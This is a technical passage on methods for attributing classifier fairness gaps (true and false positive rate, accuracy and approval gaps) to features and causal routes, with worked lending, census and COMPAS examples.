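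Cancellation also occurs in real data. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues trained a classifier on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, using only age, education, weekly hours and marital status. The classifier's true positive rate was about 0.24 higher for men than for women. Age contributed 0.22 to this gap, hours 0.14 and education 0.03, for a total of 0.39, but marital status contributed −0.15, offsetting more than a third of that total. Their published figures are twice as large because they divide every rate by 0.5, the rate of a random classifier.

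Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues (2024) reached a very different result for marital status in *Explaining contributions of features towards unfairness in classifiers*. In the same census data, they found that marital status and "relationship", a feature with values such as husband and wife, increased the equalized odds disparity the most. Their model had ten features instead of four, and they measured the disparity as the sum of the two absolute gaps. The sign of a contribution therefore describes a feature's role in one particular model and does not show whether marital status helps or hurts women in general.

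Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, propose a way to measure cancellation:

Cancellation ratio = 1 − |gap| / (sum of the absolute contributions)

The ratio is 0 if all contributions have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For the linear lender it is 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75. They calculated it for neural networks that detect skin cancer and glaucoma, where the "features" are the numbers that the network computes from an image before a final linear step. When training penalized differences in scores between groups with the same diagnosis, the versions with the smallest equalized odds gaps at nearly full accuracy had ratios between 0.63 and 0.83, so most of the differences between groups cancelled out. Penalizing the separate contributions as well lowered the ratio to between 0.29 and 0.46 and also reduced the equalized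 odds gaps.

These ratios are hard to interpret, however, because a network's internal numbers have no natural units or directions, and one can rotate them into a new set that produces exactly the same scores. A suitable rotation puts the whole score into a single number, which makes the ratio 0 even though the network and its gap have not changed. Income and job time do not have this problem because each has a meaning of its own. Özbulak and colleagues treat the ratio only as a diagnostic, since a model with large contributions that all point the same way would be worse but have a ratio of 0.

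### Why accuracy leaves a residual

The features' contributions add up exactly to the gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates and approval rates, but not to the accuracy gap, because accuracy depends on the label as well as the score.

The weight that a classifier puts on a person's true label is Yf + (1−Y)(1−f), which equals (1−Y) + (2Y−1)f. The first term does not involve the features, so it cancels when the Shapley formula subtracts one value from another. The factor 2Y−1 in the second term is +1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters. Each feature's contribution to accuracy is therefore its ordinary Shapley value, with the sign reversed for defaulters because raising a defaulter's score makes the classifier less accurate.

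One person's contributions to accuracy therefore add up to (2Y−1)(f(x) − μ). Averaging over group a, whose base rate is π_a, gives:

Sum for group a = Accuracy_a − [π_a·μ + (1−π_a)(1−μ)]

The bracket is the accuracy that the lender would have if it gave everyone the same score, μ. Begley and colleagues find a similar offset when they divide a model's overall accuracy, and explain that it reflects the balance of the labels and belongs to no feature. When one compares groups, the offset cancels only in part:

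Sum of contributions = accuracy gap − (π₁ − π₀)(2μ − 1)

The last term is the residual. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or the mean score is exactly one half.

An accuracy gap can exist even when no feature affects the score. Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score of 0.9, and the base rates of repayment are 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. Expected accuracy is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 in group 1 and 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42 in group 0. The gap of 0.16 can't be attributed to any feature, because the lender uses none. It arises because a high score is more accurate in the group where more applicants repay.

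The residual can also make up most of the gap in a realistic case. The earlier lender with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 satisfied equalized odds but had an accuracy gap of 0.06. If the groups are the same size, the lender approves 57% of all applicants, so the residual is 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.042 and only 0.018 is left to divide among the features. Even this 0.018 exists only because the base rates differ. For the original lender, with accuracies of 76% and 72%, the overall approval rate is close to one half and the residual is only −0.008.

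It is better to report the residual on its own line, because any way of spreading it over the features to make the figures add up would be arbitrary. The contributions to the true positive and false positive rate gaps, which have no residual, then show how much of the part outside the residual reflects different treatment of people with the same label.

### When a model stops using sex

When a model uses sex or race as an input, some researchers have hoped to tell whether the model is fair from the Shapley value of that feature alone.

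*Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2020) turns this idea into tests for three of the fairness measures. For demographic parity, the protected attribute's Shapley values should be close to zero. For equal opportunity, they should have similar distributions in both groups among people whose true label is favourable, and for equalized odds this should hold for each true label. Jain and colleagues applied the tests to COMPAS, the risk score for defendants. They could not inspect COMPAS, so they trained a substitute model to imitate it, with race as an input. The Shapley values of race had an average size of 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race at random. The distributions for black and white defendants were also much further apart than with shuffled race, both for those who reoffended and for those who did not.

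The tests are sound in one situation, when the model is linear and all its features, including the protected one, are independent of each other. Mougan and colleagues prove that the protected attribute's Shapley values are then all zero exactly when the score is independent of the group. Such independence is rare in practice, because other features usually carry some information about the group.

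Their counterexample needs only two features. The first, x, takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The second is the group, which equals x², so everyone belongs to group 1 or group 4. The score depends only on x and might be, for example, 0.5 + 0.2x. The group then has a Shapley value of zero for every person under either of the two common ways of filling in absent features. Yet people in group 1 score 0.3 or 0.7, and people in group 4 score 0.1 or 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the lender would approve half of group 4 and nobody in group 1.

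Lundberg's method also fails to explain the approval gap in this example when applied to the scores. The mean score is 0.5 in both groups, so every contribution to the gap in scores is zero. Applying the method to the approvals instead assigns the entire gap of 0.5 to the first feature.

The shortcut also fails on ordinary data. Begley and colleagues trained a small neural network on the same census records, known as the Adult data, with sex as one of twelve features. They then trained it further with a penalty on any change in its output when they switched only a person's sex. An earlier study had used a similar technique to hide a model's unfairness from explanation methods. The network stopped using sex altogether, but it made the same prediction as before for more than 98% of people, its accuracy was unchanged, and the demographic parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

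The contribution of sex fell to zero because the output no longer depended on it. The contributions of marital status and relationship rose and made up nearly all the difference. The network was now getting the same information from these features, one of which records whether a person is a husband or a wife. Anyone who looked only at the contribution of sex would have wrongly concluded that the gap was gone.

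Begley and colleagues argue that their method resists this kind of manipulation because the contributions must still add up to the gap. They do, but one can calculate the gap without Shapley values. The method adds the separate contributions, and the experiment shows that a developer can move these from one feature to another while changing almost no decisions. The contributions describe how a model arrives at its gap, so they are a poor guide to whether the developer tried to avoid using sex.

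*FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool that looks for fairness problems in neural networks, reports a similar result for race. On the Adult data, race had an importance of only 0.010, although the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564, where 1 would mean equal rates. The paper suggests that race influences the predictions through correlated features.

A lender could pass all of Jain and colleagues' tests by deleting the protected attribute from its data, since a feature the model doesn't use has no effect on the score. But when Pelegrina and colleagues trained a model on the COMPAS data without race, it still wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones at every threshold. Age contributed most to this gap. Of the defendants under 25, 66% counted as reoffenders and 70% were black, compared with 24% and 42% of those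 over 45. A model that learns to treat youth as a sign of risk will therefore wrongly predict reoffending for more black defendants, even without data on race.

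## What happens when a feature's share is defined differently?

Filling in a missing feature with values from the overall data is one option, and other options divide the same gap differently. An analyst can also change the order in which features are added or the quantity divided among them. Any of these changes can shift much of a gap from one feature to another while the decisions stay the same.

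### Three ways to leave a feature out

Suppose a lender's records list each applicant's income as both an annual and a monthly figure. The model uses only the annual figure. Repayers in group 1 score 0.10 higher on average than repayers in group 0, and the lender wants to attribute a share of this gap to each of the two features.

The usual rule, called the marginal rule, draws values for absent features from everyone in the data. If only monthly income is present, the model receives a random person's annual income, and its average output is the population mean. Monthly income never changes the score, so annual income gets the whole 0.10.

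The conditional rule draws absent features only from people who match the applicant on the features present:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Each income figure can be worked out from the other, so the first one added moves the score from the mean to its actual value, and the second doesn't change it. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.05.

The retraining rule fits a new model to the features in S. A model trained on monthly income alone would learn to use it as the original uses annual income, so each feature again gets 0.05.

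| Rule | Annual income | Monthly income | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0 | Which inputs does this model turn into a gap? |
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | Which features carry information about the scores behind the gap? |
| Retraining | 0.05 | 0.05 | How much does a feature add to the gap, on average, when the lender builds models with and without it? |

The conditional and retraining rules often agree. If a score is the true probability of repayment given all the features, averaging it over the missing features gives the true probability given the remaining ones, which is also what a well-trained smaller model would learn. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige used recordings of brain activity to test whether the two rules also give similar accuracy. They trained a separate seizure detector on the data up to each moment, and its accuracy closely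 matched the accuracy they got by averaging a single detector's output over the later, missing data.

The retraining rule can still assign part of the gap to a feature that the final model never uses. Suppose a lender's training procedure keeps only the most predictive feature. When income and debts are both available, it keeps income, and the gap is 0.10. With debts alone, the gap is 0.04. Income therefore adds 0.10 if it is added first and 0.06 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.08, and debts get the other 0.02. The marginal rule would give debts nothing. Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe retraining as part of the Shapley method, but it is only one version of the method, and it describes how the lender builds models more than it describes the model now in use.

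Deleting a feature with a share of 0.05 also doesn't necessarily narrow the gap by 0.05. If the lender deletes only one of the income figures and retrains the model, the gap stays at 0.10. It closes only when both are deleted.

The marginal rule always gives zero to a feature the model ignores, which is an advantage when auditing an existing model. But it can create combinations of features that no real person could have. In Frye and colleagues' example from census data, it can combine "never married" with "husband". The training data contained no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. The conditional rule avoids such combinations, but the analyst has to estimate how the missing features depend on the ones present, which is difficult when there are many features and few people match on all of them.

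The conditional rule also assigns credit to features that the model doesn't use. In the experiment by Begley and colleagues in which a network stopped using sex, the rule would probably still have given credit to sex, because sex helps to predict marital status. That credit would be misleading about which features the network uses but correct about who gets the higher scores.

### Putting causes before effects

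The equal split between the two incomes follows from symmetry, one of four conditions that together single out the Shapley value. Symmetry requires that two features get equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition. Frye and colleagues drop this condition because one of the features may be the cause of the other. Their asymmetric Shapley value is a weighted average over orders:

φ_i = Σ_π w(π) × [v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before it)]

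The sum runs over all orders π, and the weights w(π) add up to 1. An analyst who knows that one feature causes another can give zero weight to every order in which the effect comes first. The cause then gets credit for all the information it provides about the score, including through its effects. Partial knowledge of the causal order is enough, because features whose order is unknown can still join in any order. The contributions still add up and are still linear, so the analyst can average them within each group and subtract one group's averages from the other's, as before.

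Frye and colleagues tried this on a neural network trained on the census income data, dividing its accuracy among twelve features. The marginal rule gave marital status a larger share than "relationship", but the two are so closely correlated that the conditional rule gave them equal shares. When the researchers required age, sex, race and native country to come before the other eight features, sex went from a relatively small share to the largest, about three percentage points of accuracy. That is a substantial part of the network's improvement over always guessing the more common income class, since the network was right 85% of the time and guessing would have been right 76% of the time.

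The reverse order can help show whether an influence is acceptable. Frye and colleagues invented two sets of college admissions data, each recording gender, test score and department. In the first, the college admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, only because women more often applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men at the college also recommended other men more often than they recommended women, and the admission rates were 64% and 36%. The data did not record these recommendations. Ordinary Shapley values did not distinguish the two data sets, because the classifiers used all three features in both cases. When department had to come before gender, gender's share was zero in the first data set and clearly positive in the second.

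This test depends on judging differences due to department acceptable. Someone who thinks the college steers women towards the competitive department would not accept the zero as proof of fairness. Frye and colleagues also warn that a wrong causal order defeats the purpose of the method.

The conditional rule creates a further difficulty for error-rate gaps when sex comes first. If only an applicant's sex is known, the best estimate of the decision is the approval rate for that sex, whether or not the applicant would repay, so the contribution of sex to every gap equals the demographic parity gap. For the original lender, sex would contribute 0.24 to both the true positive rate gap of 0.20 and the false positive rate gap of 0.10, leaving −0.04 and −0.14 for the other features. Drawing absent features only from people with the same label would fix the mismatch, but it would attribute the whole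 of each gap to sex. Putting sex first therefore reveals little about errors beyond the gaps themselves.

### Using the error rate as the payoff

The methods above divide each person's score and then average. Pelegrina and colleagues instead make a group's error rate the payoff. They pick a threshold t, train a model on the features in S, and compute:

v(S) = (the group's rate at threshold t) − (a random classifier's rate)

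Shapley values can divide each group's true positive rate, false positive rate or other performance measure among the features. If the random classifier's rate is the same for both groups, it cancels out, and the differences between the groups' feature contributions add up to the gap in actual decisions.

The main benefit is being able to follow a feature's contribution as the threshold moves. A past bankruptcy might push applicants below 0.3 but have little effect on who scores above 0.7. It could then produce most of the gap for a lenient lender with a threshold of 0.3 and hardly any for a strict one with a threshold of 0.7. An average score would not show this difference. The drawback is the amount of computing, since ten features require 1,023 trained models, although each model can be used for every threshold.

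If the payoff is accuracy, the residual can disappear. A classifier that tosses a fair coin is right half the time in both groups, whatever their base rates, so the features' contributions add up to the whole accuracy gap. The earlier lender with equalized odds had an accuracy gap of 0.06, of which 0.042 was residual. With accuracy as the payoff, the features' shares would add up to the full 0.06. Those shares would still include the effect of the base rates, but it would be harder to see.

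The sum of absolute gaps that Pelegrina and colleagues use for equalized odds can hide the effects of individual features. Suppose a model trained on income alone has a true positive rate gap of 0.10, a model trained on debts alone has a gap of −0.10, and a model trained on both has no gap. The signed contributions are +0.10 for income and −0.10 for debts. With the absolute gap as the payoff, each feature adds 0.10 if it comes first and removes 0.10 if it comes second, so both contributions average to zero.

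### Two stages

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues add a stage in which the players are the groups themselves. The payoff for a set of groups is the true positive rate among their members divided by a baseline β, the rate of a random classifier. With two groups, the Shapley values are:

φ₁ = ½ [v(both) + v(1) − v(0)]

φ₀ = ½ [v(both) + v(0) − v(1)]

Subtracting the second from the first leaves v(1) − v(0), which equals (TPR₁ − TPR₀)/β. So for two groups, the first stage produces only the ordinary gap divided by a constant. In the census data, the values were 1.047 for men and 0.565 for women. Multiplying their difference by the baseline of 0.5 gives the gap of 0.24.

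Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also report that men account for 65% of the classifier's improvement over the baseline and women for 35%. These percentages depend on the overall true positive rate, which was about 0.80, as well as on the gap. If the rate had been 0.40 with the same gap, the split would have been 80% to 20%.

With three or more groups, the first stage also compares the groups after pooling each with others. The result then depends on the groups' sizes and no longer matches the simple gap between any two of them.

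The second stage divides each group's value among the features. Because the formula for φ₀ subtracts the men's rate, a feature that helped only men would appear to hurt women, even if no woman's outcome changed. For example, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues report that age contributes −0.006 to the women's value, although age slightly raises the women's true positive rate.

One can recover each feature's contribution to the groups' actual rates, because the pooled rate is an average weighted by the number of high earners in each group, which was 2,862 men and 501 women. The results are:

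| Feature | Men's true positive rate | Women's true positive rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Weekly hours | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Education | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Marital status | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

Age and hours help the classifier find high-earning men but are almost useless for finding high-earning women. Marital status helps with both, but more with women. Reducing its role would probably make the classifier worse at recognizing high earners of both sexes, especially women.

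### Five rules for sharing

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues repeated the division with four alternatives to the Shapley value. Like the Shapley value, all four are linear, treat equivalent features equally and produce shares that add up to the total. The equal surplus value gives each feature what it achieves alone and splits the remainder, positive or negative, equally among the features. The consensus value is the average of the equal surplus and Shapley values. The solidarity value makes the features in a coalition share their marginal contributions, which pulls the shares closer together. The least squares prenucleolus chooses the shares that treat the coalitions as evenly as possible.

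The published figures use different scales because the solidarity value halves the first-stage difference between the groups. They are converted here to contributions to the true positive rate gap of 0.24.

| Rule | Age | Weekly hours | Education | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| Least squares prenucleolus | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| Consensus | 0.31 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.17 |
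| Equal surplus | 0.41 | 0.11 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Solidarity | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.02 |

Under all five rules, age and hours widen the gap and marital status narrows it. The sign of education's share depends on the rule, and age's share ranges from 0.13 to 0.41. The directions for the three main features are therefore fairly secure, but the sizes depend heavily on the rule.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues settle disagreements by majority vote, counting a feature as a source of unfairness if it passes a significance test under at least three of the five rules. The vote is weaker evidence than it looks because the rules are not independent. The consensus value is by definition halfway between two of the others, and the least squares prenucleolus is nearly identical to the Shapley value in these data.

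Another weakness of equal surplus is that it can give a nonzero share to a feature that contributes nothing. Suppose two features contain the same information, so that either one alone, or both together, produce a gap of 0.09, and a third feature has no effect. The two features' separate gaps add up to 0.18, but together they produce only 0.09, so the surplus is −0.09. Equal surplus divides this equally among the three features, which gives shares of 0.06, 0.06 and −0.03. The Shapley value would give 0.045, 0.045 and 0. Education's negative share under equal surplus may arise in a similar way.

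Equal surplus is much faster, however, because it needs only the result for each feature alone and for all of them together. For 20 features, that means 21 evaluations instead of more than a million. It is useful for a first look at a large model, but a poor basis for concluding that a particular feature is responsible for a gap.

### Dividing variance instead of averages

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, take a different route and divide the variance of the decisions. If a group's approval rate is p, the variance of its decisions is p(1−p), so dividing the variance by 1−p gives back p. The demographic parity gap is therefore:

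Gap = Var(Ŷ | A=1)/(1−p₁) − Var(Ŷ | A=0)/(1−p₀)

Global sensitivity analysis, a standard technique, splits a variance into parts due to each feature alone and parts due to combinations of features. Applying it to both groups and subtracting one group's parts from the other's gives what Ghosh and colleagues call fairness influence functions.

Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that approves people for health insurance based on fitness and income. It approves 69.5% of young people and 16.5% of elderly people, a gap of 0.53. Fitness contributes 0.355, income 0.098 and the two jointly 0.055. The total is 0.507 rather than 0.53 because the method estimates the parts by fitting smooth curves. They then lowered the income requirement for less fit applicants, who are mostly elderly and tend to have higher incomes, and the gap nearly vanished. Fitness's contribution barely changed,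 at 0.322, but income's fell to −0.388.

Reporting joint effects separately is an advantage. Shapley values include these effects but divide each one equally among the features involved, although Ghosh and colleagues say that earlier methods leave them out. If a lender approves only people with both a high income and a long time in their job, Shapley values would show a share for each feature but not that the combination matters.

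For equalized odds, Ghosh and colleagues add the true label as an input. The formula then gives the true positive rate gap when applied only to repayers, and the false positive rate gap when applied only to defaulters. For example, the original lender approves 80% and 60% of repayers in the two groups, so the variances are 0.16 and 0.24. Dividing these by the shares of repayers rejected, 0.2 and 0.4, gives approval rates of 0.80 and 0.60, a gap of 0.20.

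In tests on real data, Ghosh and colleagues found that their method's contributions came closer to adding up to the gap than those of SHAP-based methods. But Shapley values computed exactly for the decisions themselves add up to the full gap in decisions. If a SHAP-based method falls short, the cause must be approximation or the use of a different output, such as the score, rather than the Shapley value itself.

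A more serious problem is that variance does not show whether a feature helps or harms a group. A feature's contribution shows in which group the decisions vary more with that feature, after scaling, and this need not be the group it helps. For example, a lender might openly discriminate by approving men with incomes above 0.2 and women with incomes above 0.6, where incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both sexes. The approval rates are then 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women. Sex does not vary within either group, so income explains all the variance in each group's decisions. The fairness influence functions therefore attribute the whole gap of 0.40 to income and none to sex, although men and women have the same income distribution. Shapley values under the marginal rule, by contrast, give sex 0.40 and income zero.

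This follows from the definition, since the method measures only variation within groups. It can give sensible answers when the model does not use the group and the other features vary widely within each group, as in the insurance example. But it is not a safe way to tell whether a model uses a protected attribute.

Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, use variance to measure the influence of the group itself. Their index for equalized odds rests on the quantity E[Var(E[f | A, Y] | Y)], the variation between groups among people with the same label, averaged over the labels. With two groups, it equals:

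P(Y=1)·q₁(1−q₁)·(TPR gap)² + P(Y=0)·q₀(1−q₀)·(FPR gap)²

Here q₁ is group 1's share of the repayers and q₀ is its share of the defaulters. For the original lender, the two terms are 0.0048 and 0.0012, which add up to 0.006. Replacing a model's decisions with its errors gives a similar index for accuracy parity.

The index is zero only when both gaps are zero, but like the maximum and mean of the absolute gaps, it doesn't depend on their signs. It also shrinks when one group is small. If group 1 made up 1% of repayers instead of 60%, the same true positive rate gap would add about a twenty-fourth as much to the index, which is a flaw in a measure meant to protect minorities.

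The approach is more useful for protected attributes that the ordinary gaps measure badly. It works for continuous attributes such as age, and it can detect discrimination against combinations of groups. A lender that approved only white men and black women could have equal approval rates by sex and by race, but the index for sex and race together would be at its maximum.

Bénesse and colleagues also separate a feature's direct influence from what they call its "bouncing" influence, which passes through correlated features. In a classifier trained on the census data, much of the influence of sex was bouncing, and the difference was even larger for age. However, these results concern the model's output in general, not its errors.

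In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2022) compare the groups' whole distributions of scores, rather than just their means or variances. For scores between 0 and 1, their measure equals the absolute gap in approval rates averaged over every possible threshold. In the earlier example where one group scores 0.3 or 0.7 and the other 0.1 or 0.9, the mean scores are equal but the measure is 0.2. They split the measure into a part that favours each group, here 0.1 and 0.1, and use Shapley values to divide it among the features.

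## How much of an error-rate gap is direct, indirect or spurious?

Shapley values show which features contribute to a classifier's gap between groups, but not why the groups differ on those features. Black defendants may have more prior convictions than white defendants partly because of race, for example through heavier policing, whereas a difference in age has another cause. *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) divides an error-rate gap according to how group membership is connected to the prediction.

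### Three routes from race to a prediction

Their method starts from a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Their graph for COMPAS has five variables: race (A), prior convictions (W), other demographics such as age and sex (Z), reoffending (Y) and the prediction (Ŷ). Here A is 1 for black defendants and 0 for white defendants. As in the earlier COMPAS calculations, the label 1 means reoffending, so a false positive is a non-reoffender rated high-risk. Race can be connected to the prediction in three ways:

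- Direct (A → Ŷ): the tool reads race itself.
- Indirect (A → W → Ŷ): race affects prior convictions, and the tool reads those. A variable in the middle of such a chain is a mediator.
- Spurious (A ↔ Z → Ŷ): race does not cause age, but some unknown common cause links them, and the tool reads age. "Spurious" means only that the connection is not causal. The resulting gap is real.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can hide an effect or create a false one. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine a system that fires 5.8% of teachers whether their classes start the year weak or strong. The school's location affects both the level of a teacher's class and the teacher's risk of being fired. The system would fire 13% of teachers if they all had weak classes and 4.4% if they all had strong ones.

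Zhang and Bareinboim use an extreme case to show that an error-rate gap cannot distinguish direct, indirect and spurious effects. In their example, race, priors and demographics always have the same value, and each of three classifiers uses only one of them. All three rate every black non-reoffender high-risk and no white non-reoffender high-risk, so the false positive rate gap is always 1. The marginal Shapley rule would also distinguish these classifiers, because they use different inputs. But it would not show that race affects priors and does not affect age, a difference that could matter to a court. Zhang and Bareinboim point out that American discrimination law requires a causal connection between a practice and a disparity, so an unequal error rate is not enough on its own.

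### Changing one route at a time

The analyst measures each route using counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened to the same person in different circumstances. Calculating one requires a causal model, which consists of the causal graph and a rule for computing each variable from its causes and unobserved background factors. The analyst keeps a person's background factors fixed, changes their race in the model, and recalculates the variables that race affects.

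Let R(a, a′ | g) be the share of non-reoffenders in group g whom the tool would rate high-risk if it read their race as a and their priors as what they would have been under race a′. The actual false positive rates are R(0, 0 | 0) for white defendants and R(1, 1 | 1) for black defendants. Zhang and Bareinboim define three counterfactual error rates, each a thought experiment:

- Direct: change the race that the tool reads for white non-reoffenders, but leave their priors alone. The effect is R(1, 0 | 0) − R(0, 0 | 0).
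- Indirect: give the same people the priors they would have had if they were black, but let the tool read their race as white. The effect is R(0, 1 | 0) − R(0, 0 | 0).
- Spurious: compare black and white non-reoffenders as if all of them were white. The effect is R(0, 0 | 1) − R(0, 0 | 0).

These definitions change race from 0 to 1. Swapping the zeros and ones that stand for race gives the reverse effects, from 1 to 0. The explanation formula combines both kinds:

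Gap = Direct(0→1) − Indirect(1→0) − Spurious(1→0)

The direct and indirect effects are both for white non-reoffenders. The proof adds and subtracts two terms:

R(1, 1 | 1) − R(0, 0 | 0) = [R(1, 0 | 0) − R(0, 0 | 0)] + [R(1, 1 | 0) − R(1, 0 | 0)] + [R(1, 1 | 1) − R(1, 1 | 0)]

The first bracket is the direct effect. The other two are the indirect and spurious effects of the reverse change, with their signs flipped. The decomposition works for any classifier and any causal model, linear or not.

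Suppose a tool rates a defendant high-risk with probability 0.10, plus 0.10 for being black, 0.20 for having priors, 0.20 for being under 25, and another 0.10 for being both black and having priors. Among white non-reoffenders, 30% have priors and 40% are under 25. If these white non-reoffenders had been black, 50% would have had priors. Among black non-reoffenders, 50% have priors and 60% are under 25.

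| Race read by the tool | Share with priors | Share under 25 | Rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Black | 30% | 40% | 0.37 |
| Black | 50% | 40% | 0.43 |
| Black | 50% | 60% | 0.47 |

The gap of 0.23 therefore consists of 0.13 direct, 0.06 indirect and 0.04 spurious.

The sizes of the direct and indirect parts depend on the order of the changes. If the priors change before the race, the indirect part is 0.04 and the direct part 0.15, because the tool penalizes priors more heavily in black defendants. Zhang and Bareinboim list four valid versions of the formula, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018), found the minus signs unintuitive and doubted that the formula would help in practice. The signs are only a matter of notation, as the three positive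 steps in the table show, but the dependence on order is a real ambiguity.

Zhang and Bareinboim had earlier published a similar formula for the demographic parity gap, and most causal tools still split that gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. For example, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) reports that women in the Adult census data are about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and attributes about 16 of those points to a direct effect. Error-rate gaps need their own formula because they compare only people with the same label.

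### How conditioning on the label creates a connection

Comparing only people with the same label can make unrelated causes of that label statistically dependent. In the COMPAS graph, race (A) and age (Z) both affect reoffending (Y). The path A → Y ← Z therefore has two arrows pointing into Y, which makes Y a collider. A collider normally blocks its path, but conditioning on it makes the path active, so race and age can become dependent.

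Suppose half of black defendants and half of white defendants are under 25, so race and age are unrelated. The recorded label is rearrest. White defendants aged 25 or over have a 20% chance of being rearrested. Being under 25 adds 30 percentage points, and being black adds another 30 because of heavier policing. A tool rates everyone under 25 high-risk and nobody else, so its demographic parity gap is zero.

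Now suppose each group has 100 older and 100 younger defendants. Among the white defendants, 80 older and 50 younger ones avoid rearrest, so the false positive rate is 50/130, or 38%. Among the black defendants, 50 older and 20 younger ones avoid it, so the rate is 20/70, or 29%. The false positive rate gap is −0.10, and all of it is spurious. Black defendants are policed more heavily, so those who avoid rearrest are more likely to come from the older group than white defendants who avoid it.

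A spurious error-rate gap can therefore come partly or entirely from the way the measure selects people, so the groups' ages need not differ in the wider population.

Conditioning on the label can also remove a connection between group and a feature. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) describes both cases. If group affects a feature only through the label (A → Y → feature), the feature carries no information about group among people with the same label, so a classifier that uses only this feature satisfies equalized odds.

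An early version of Zhang and Bareinboim's paper described the dependence created by conditioning as an extra mechanism. A NIPS reviewer objected that learning someone's label changes what an analyst can infer but not any causal process, and suggested the term "active pathways". The distinction matters for remedies because a lender or court cannot remove this kind of dependence by changing how it treats people.

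### When data can identify the terms

An analyst never sees the priors that a white defendant would have had if he were black. Zhang and Bareinboim give a condition, the explanation criterion, under which ordinary data can stand in for such facts. It requires a set of observed variables C that meets three conditions:

1. C includes every feature the classifier uses that neither group nor label affects, such as age.
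2. C excludes variables on the causal paths from group or label to the other features, and anything those variables affect.
3. C blocks every non-causal path from group or label to those other features.

If such a set exists, the analyst can estimate a white defendant's counterfactual priors from the actual priors of black defendants with the same label and values of C. A fast algorithm can search the graph for a suitable set.

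In the COMPAS graph, a tool that uses priors fails the test. Prior convictions (W) affect reoffending (Y), so the arrow from W to Y is a non-causal path from label to priors, with no variable on it to condition on. A white defendant's short record may be part of the reason he did not reoffend. To work out what his record would have been if he were black, the analyst would need to know how his two possible records are related, and nobody observes both. Removing priors from the tool solves the problem, but it also removes the indirect route that the method was meant to measure.

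The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, and it is stricter than the direct term requires. Anyone who can run the classifier can calculate that term without a causal graph, by taking white non-reoffenders with their actual priors and ages and changing only the race that the tool reads. Subtracting the direct term from the gap gives the sum of the indirect and spurious terms, so only the division between those two is unknown.

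In the numerical example, the direct part would still be 0.13, and the indirect and spurious parts would still add up to 0.10. But if the analyst knew nothing about the priors that white non-reoffenders would have had, the share with priors could be anything from 0 to 100%. The indirect part could then range from −0.09 to 0.21, and the spurious part from 0.19 to −0.11.

### Shrinking a gap by adding discrimination

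Zhang and Bareinboim tested the formula on simulated data with a known causal model. An ordinary classifier had a false positive rate gap of −0.476 and a direct effect of 0.381. A second classifier, trained to halve the gap, had a gap of −0.238 and the same accuracy, 90.4%, but its direct effect was 0.620. By subtraction, the indirect and spurious terms added up to about −0.86 in both classifiers, so the second had halved its gap entirely by increasing direct discrimination, which offset the other two terms. A third classifier, trained to halve each term separately, also had a gap of −0.238, with an accuracy of 90.1%. Its direct effect was 0.191, and its other two terms were −0.194 and −0.236.

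The example shows why a smaller gap can be misleading, but its numbers are doubtful. In the published simulation, 41% of people belong to group 0 and have the label 0. A gap of −0.476 means that the classifier misclassifies at least 47.6% of them, so its accuracy could not exceed about 80%. Either the published settings or the reported results must contain an error.

Another simulation concerned true positive rates. One classifier limited the combined effect of all causal routes, based on counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's prediction to be the same as it would have been if they belonged to the other group. Its direct and indirect terms were −0.102 and 0.096, so they nearly cancelled. Another classifier kept the average indirect effect over the whole population within 0.05, but the effect was 0.07 among people in group 0 with the label 1. A limit that ignores the label can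 therefore be exceeded among the people used to calculate an error rate.

The effects were smaller in the COMPAS data. Zhang and Bareinboim trained their own classifiers to predict reoffending. With race, demographics and priors as features, an ordinary classifier was 74.6% accurate and had a false positive rate gap of −0.077. Limiting the gap's size to 0.01 brought it to −0.005 and lowered accuracy to 73.7%. They did not report direct effects for these two classifiers because the features fail the explanation criterion, although they could have calculated these effects by switching the race input.

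Without priors, the direct effect was −0.066 for an ordinary classifier and 0.015 for one with a restricted gap. Restricting the direct effect itself brought it to −0.001, with an accuracy of 72.1%. Zhang and Bareinboim call the 0.015 significant, but restricting the ordinary gap had already removed most of the direct effect, unlike in the simulation. The negative signs are odd because, taken literally, they mean that the ordinary classifiers favoured black defendants, the opposite of what ProPublica found for COMPAS itself. The sizes of these effects are therefore more trustworthy than their directions.

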